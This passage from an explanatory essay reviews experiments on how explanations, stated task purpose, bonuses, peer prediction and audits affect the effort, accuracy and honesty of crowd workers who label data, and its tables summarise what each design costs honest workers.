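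When people later judged new bugs, those who had written explanations were off by an average of 6.2 points, compared with 5.5 in the control group. A second experiment had 110 people and a simpler formula for the poison, so weighing each feature carefully should have helped. The average error was 6.2 with explanations and 5.8 without, and the data supported no improvement about 11 times as strongly as an improvement. Explaining didn't change whether people relied on rules or on similar bugs they remembered. It only made them slightly less confident in the estimates they had just explained.

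There may have been little laziness to reduce in the trial, because everyone earned money for accuracy and saw the right answer after each practice round. Annotators on flat pay may get neither. Participants also explained only 8% of their practice estimates and none in the final test. Requiring annotators to explain every choice might make them more careful.

People who gave more informative explanations were not noticeably better at judging the bugs. An auditor can tell from annotators' reasons whether they have looked at the answers, but a well-written reason is weak evidence that the choice was right.

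### What workers believe their labels are for

People in a large pool may doubt that their labels matter. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested an extreme case by telling some workers that their labels would be thrown away. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk to click on the centres of cells in images. Each image had 90 cells and took about five minutes. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image and a cent less for each one after that, down to a minimum of 2 cents.

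One group learned that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers, and were thanked. A second group were told only that they were marking "objects of interest". A third group got the same description and a warning that their labels would be discarded.

| | Cancer research | No stated purpose | Labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Labelled five or more images | 46% | 37% | 34% |
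| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 68% | 65% | 61% |
| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

The cancer story increased the quantity of work but did not clearly improve its quality. It raised the share of people who labelled at least five images by about 8.5 percentage points compared with no stated purpose. Telling people that their labels would be discarded did not clearly reduce the number of images they labelled, but accuracy was 7.2 points lower when the researchers counted every image equally. The table shows a smaller gap because it gives each worker equal weight, however many images they labelled.

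The true loss of care may be larger. Slightly more people quit when they were told their labels would be discarded, and Chandler and Kapelner presume that those people would have done especially poor work. Some workers may not have believed the warning, since those who got it didn't rate the task as significantly less meaningful than those given no purpose did.

The warning that labels would be discarded also removed any reason to fear that they would be rejected. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have the same cause as the 1.5-typo shortfall among Ho and colleagues' proofreaders, who knew that finding one typo would earn their pay. To separate the effect of purpose from that of checking, a trial would have to tell people that someone would grade their labels and then discard them.

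Even so, people who had good reason to think their work was useless still marked most of the cells accurately. An annotator in a large pool has less reason to think so, since each label has at least a small effect. But clicking on visible dots requires little thought, and people may give up more readily when they have to read two long answers. Accuracy in the cell trial was also 14 points lower on images after a worker's tenth, perhaps because the people who did the most images worked too fast.

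Telling workers the purpose of their task costs little, but the stated purpose has to be true. Chandler and Kapelner used ten doctored look-alike images, so workers who thought they were helping cancer patients were mostly mistaken. Katya's managers wouldn't name their client, so they could hardly have told her what her labels were for. For some chatbot projects, an honest description of the purpose might not motivate anyone.

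### Effort, accuracy and the cost to honest workers

The designs that raised effort did not always raise accuracy, and several made honest work less rewarding.

| Change | Effort | Accuracy or honesty | Cost to honest workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 bonus for finding typos (Ho and colleagues) | Probably rose | 1.3 more typos found out of 20 | About half missed the bonus |
| $1 bonus for transcribing accents (Ho and colleagues) | Unclear | No clear change | Trying harder might not earn the bonus |
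| Peer prediction (Gao and colleagues) | Not measured | Far fewer truthful players | Lower pay than for going along with others |
| Fewer apparent audits (Nagin and colleagues) | Some people shirked more | More bad calls from those people | Colleagues could cheat more easily |
| Expecting an interview (Tetlock and Boettger) | More complex thought | Irrelevant facts had more influence | Slightly less confidence |
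| Explaining some estimates (Hoffmann and colleagues) | No change in strategy | No improvement | Extra writing and brief self-doubt |
| Saying labels help cancer research (Chandler and Kapelner) | More images | No clear change | More work at falling rates |

Honest people can lose a lot under peer prediction. In the M&M's version of the game, suppose two players always claim M&M's and the third tells the truth. The honest player earns $1.50 in the 45% of rounds when they receive an M&M and 30 cents in the rest, for an average of 84 cents. Joining the others would earn them $1.50 every round, and the extra 66 cents could persuade even someone who isn't greedy.

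Ho and colleagues' bonus did less harm to workers who missed it, because they still got their 50 cents. A company that dismissed everyone below the same mark would have lost about half of its proofreaders, including some who had read carefully but weren't good at spotting typos. Proofreading let the researchers check each worker's whole output against a list of known errors, so a company that can check only a few gold questions might need a larger bonus to get the same improvement.
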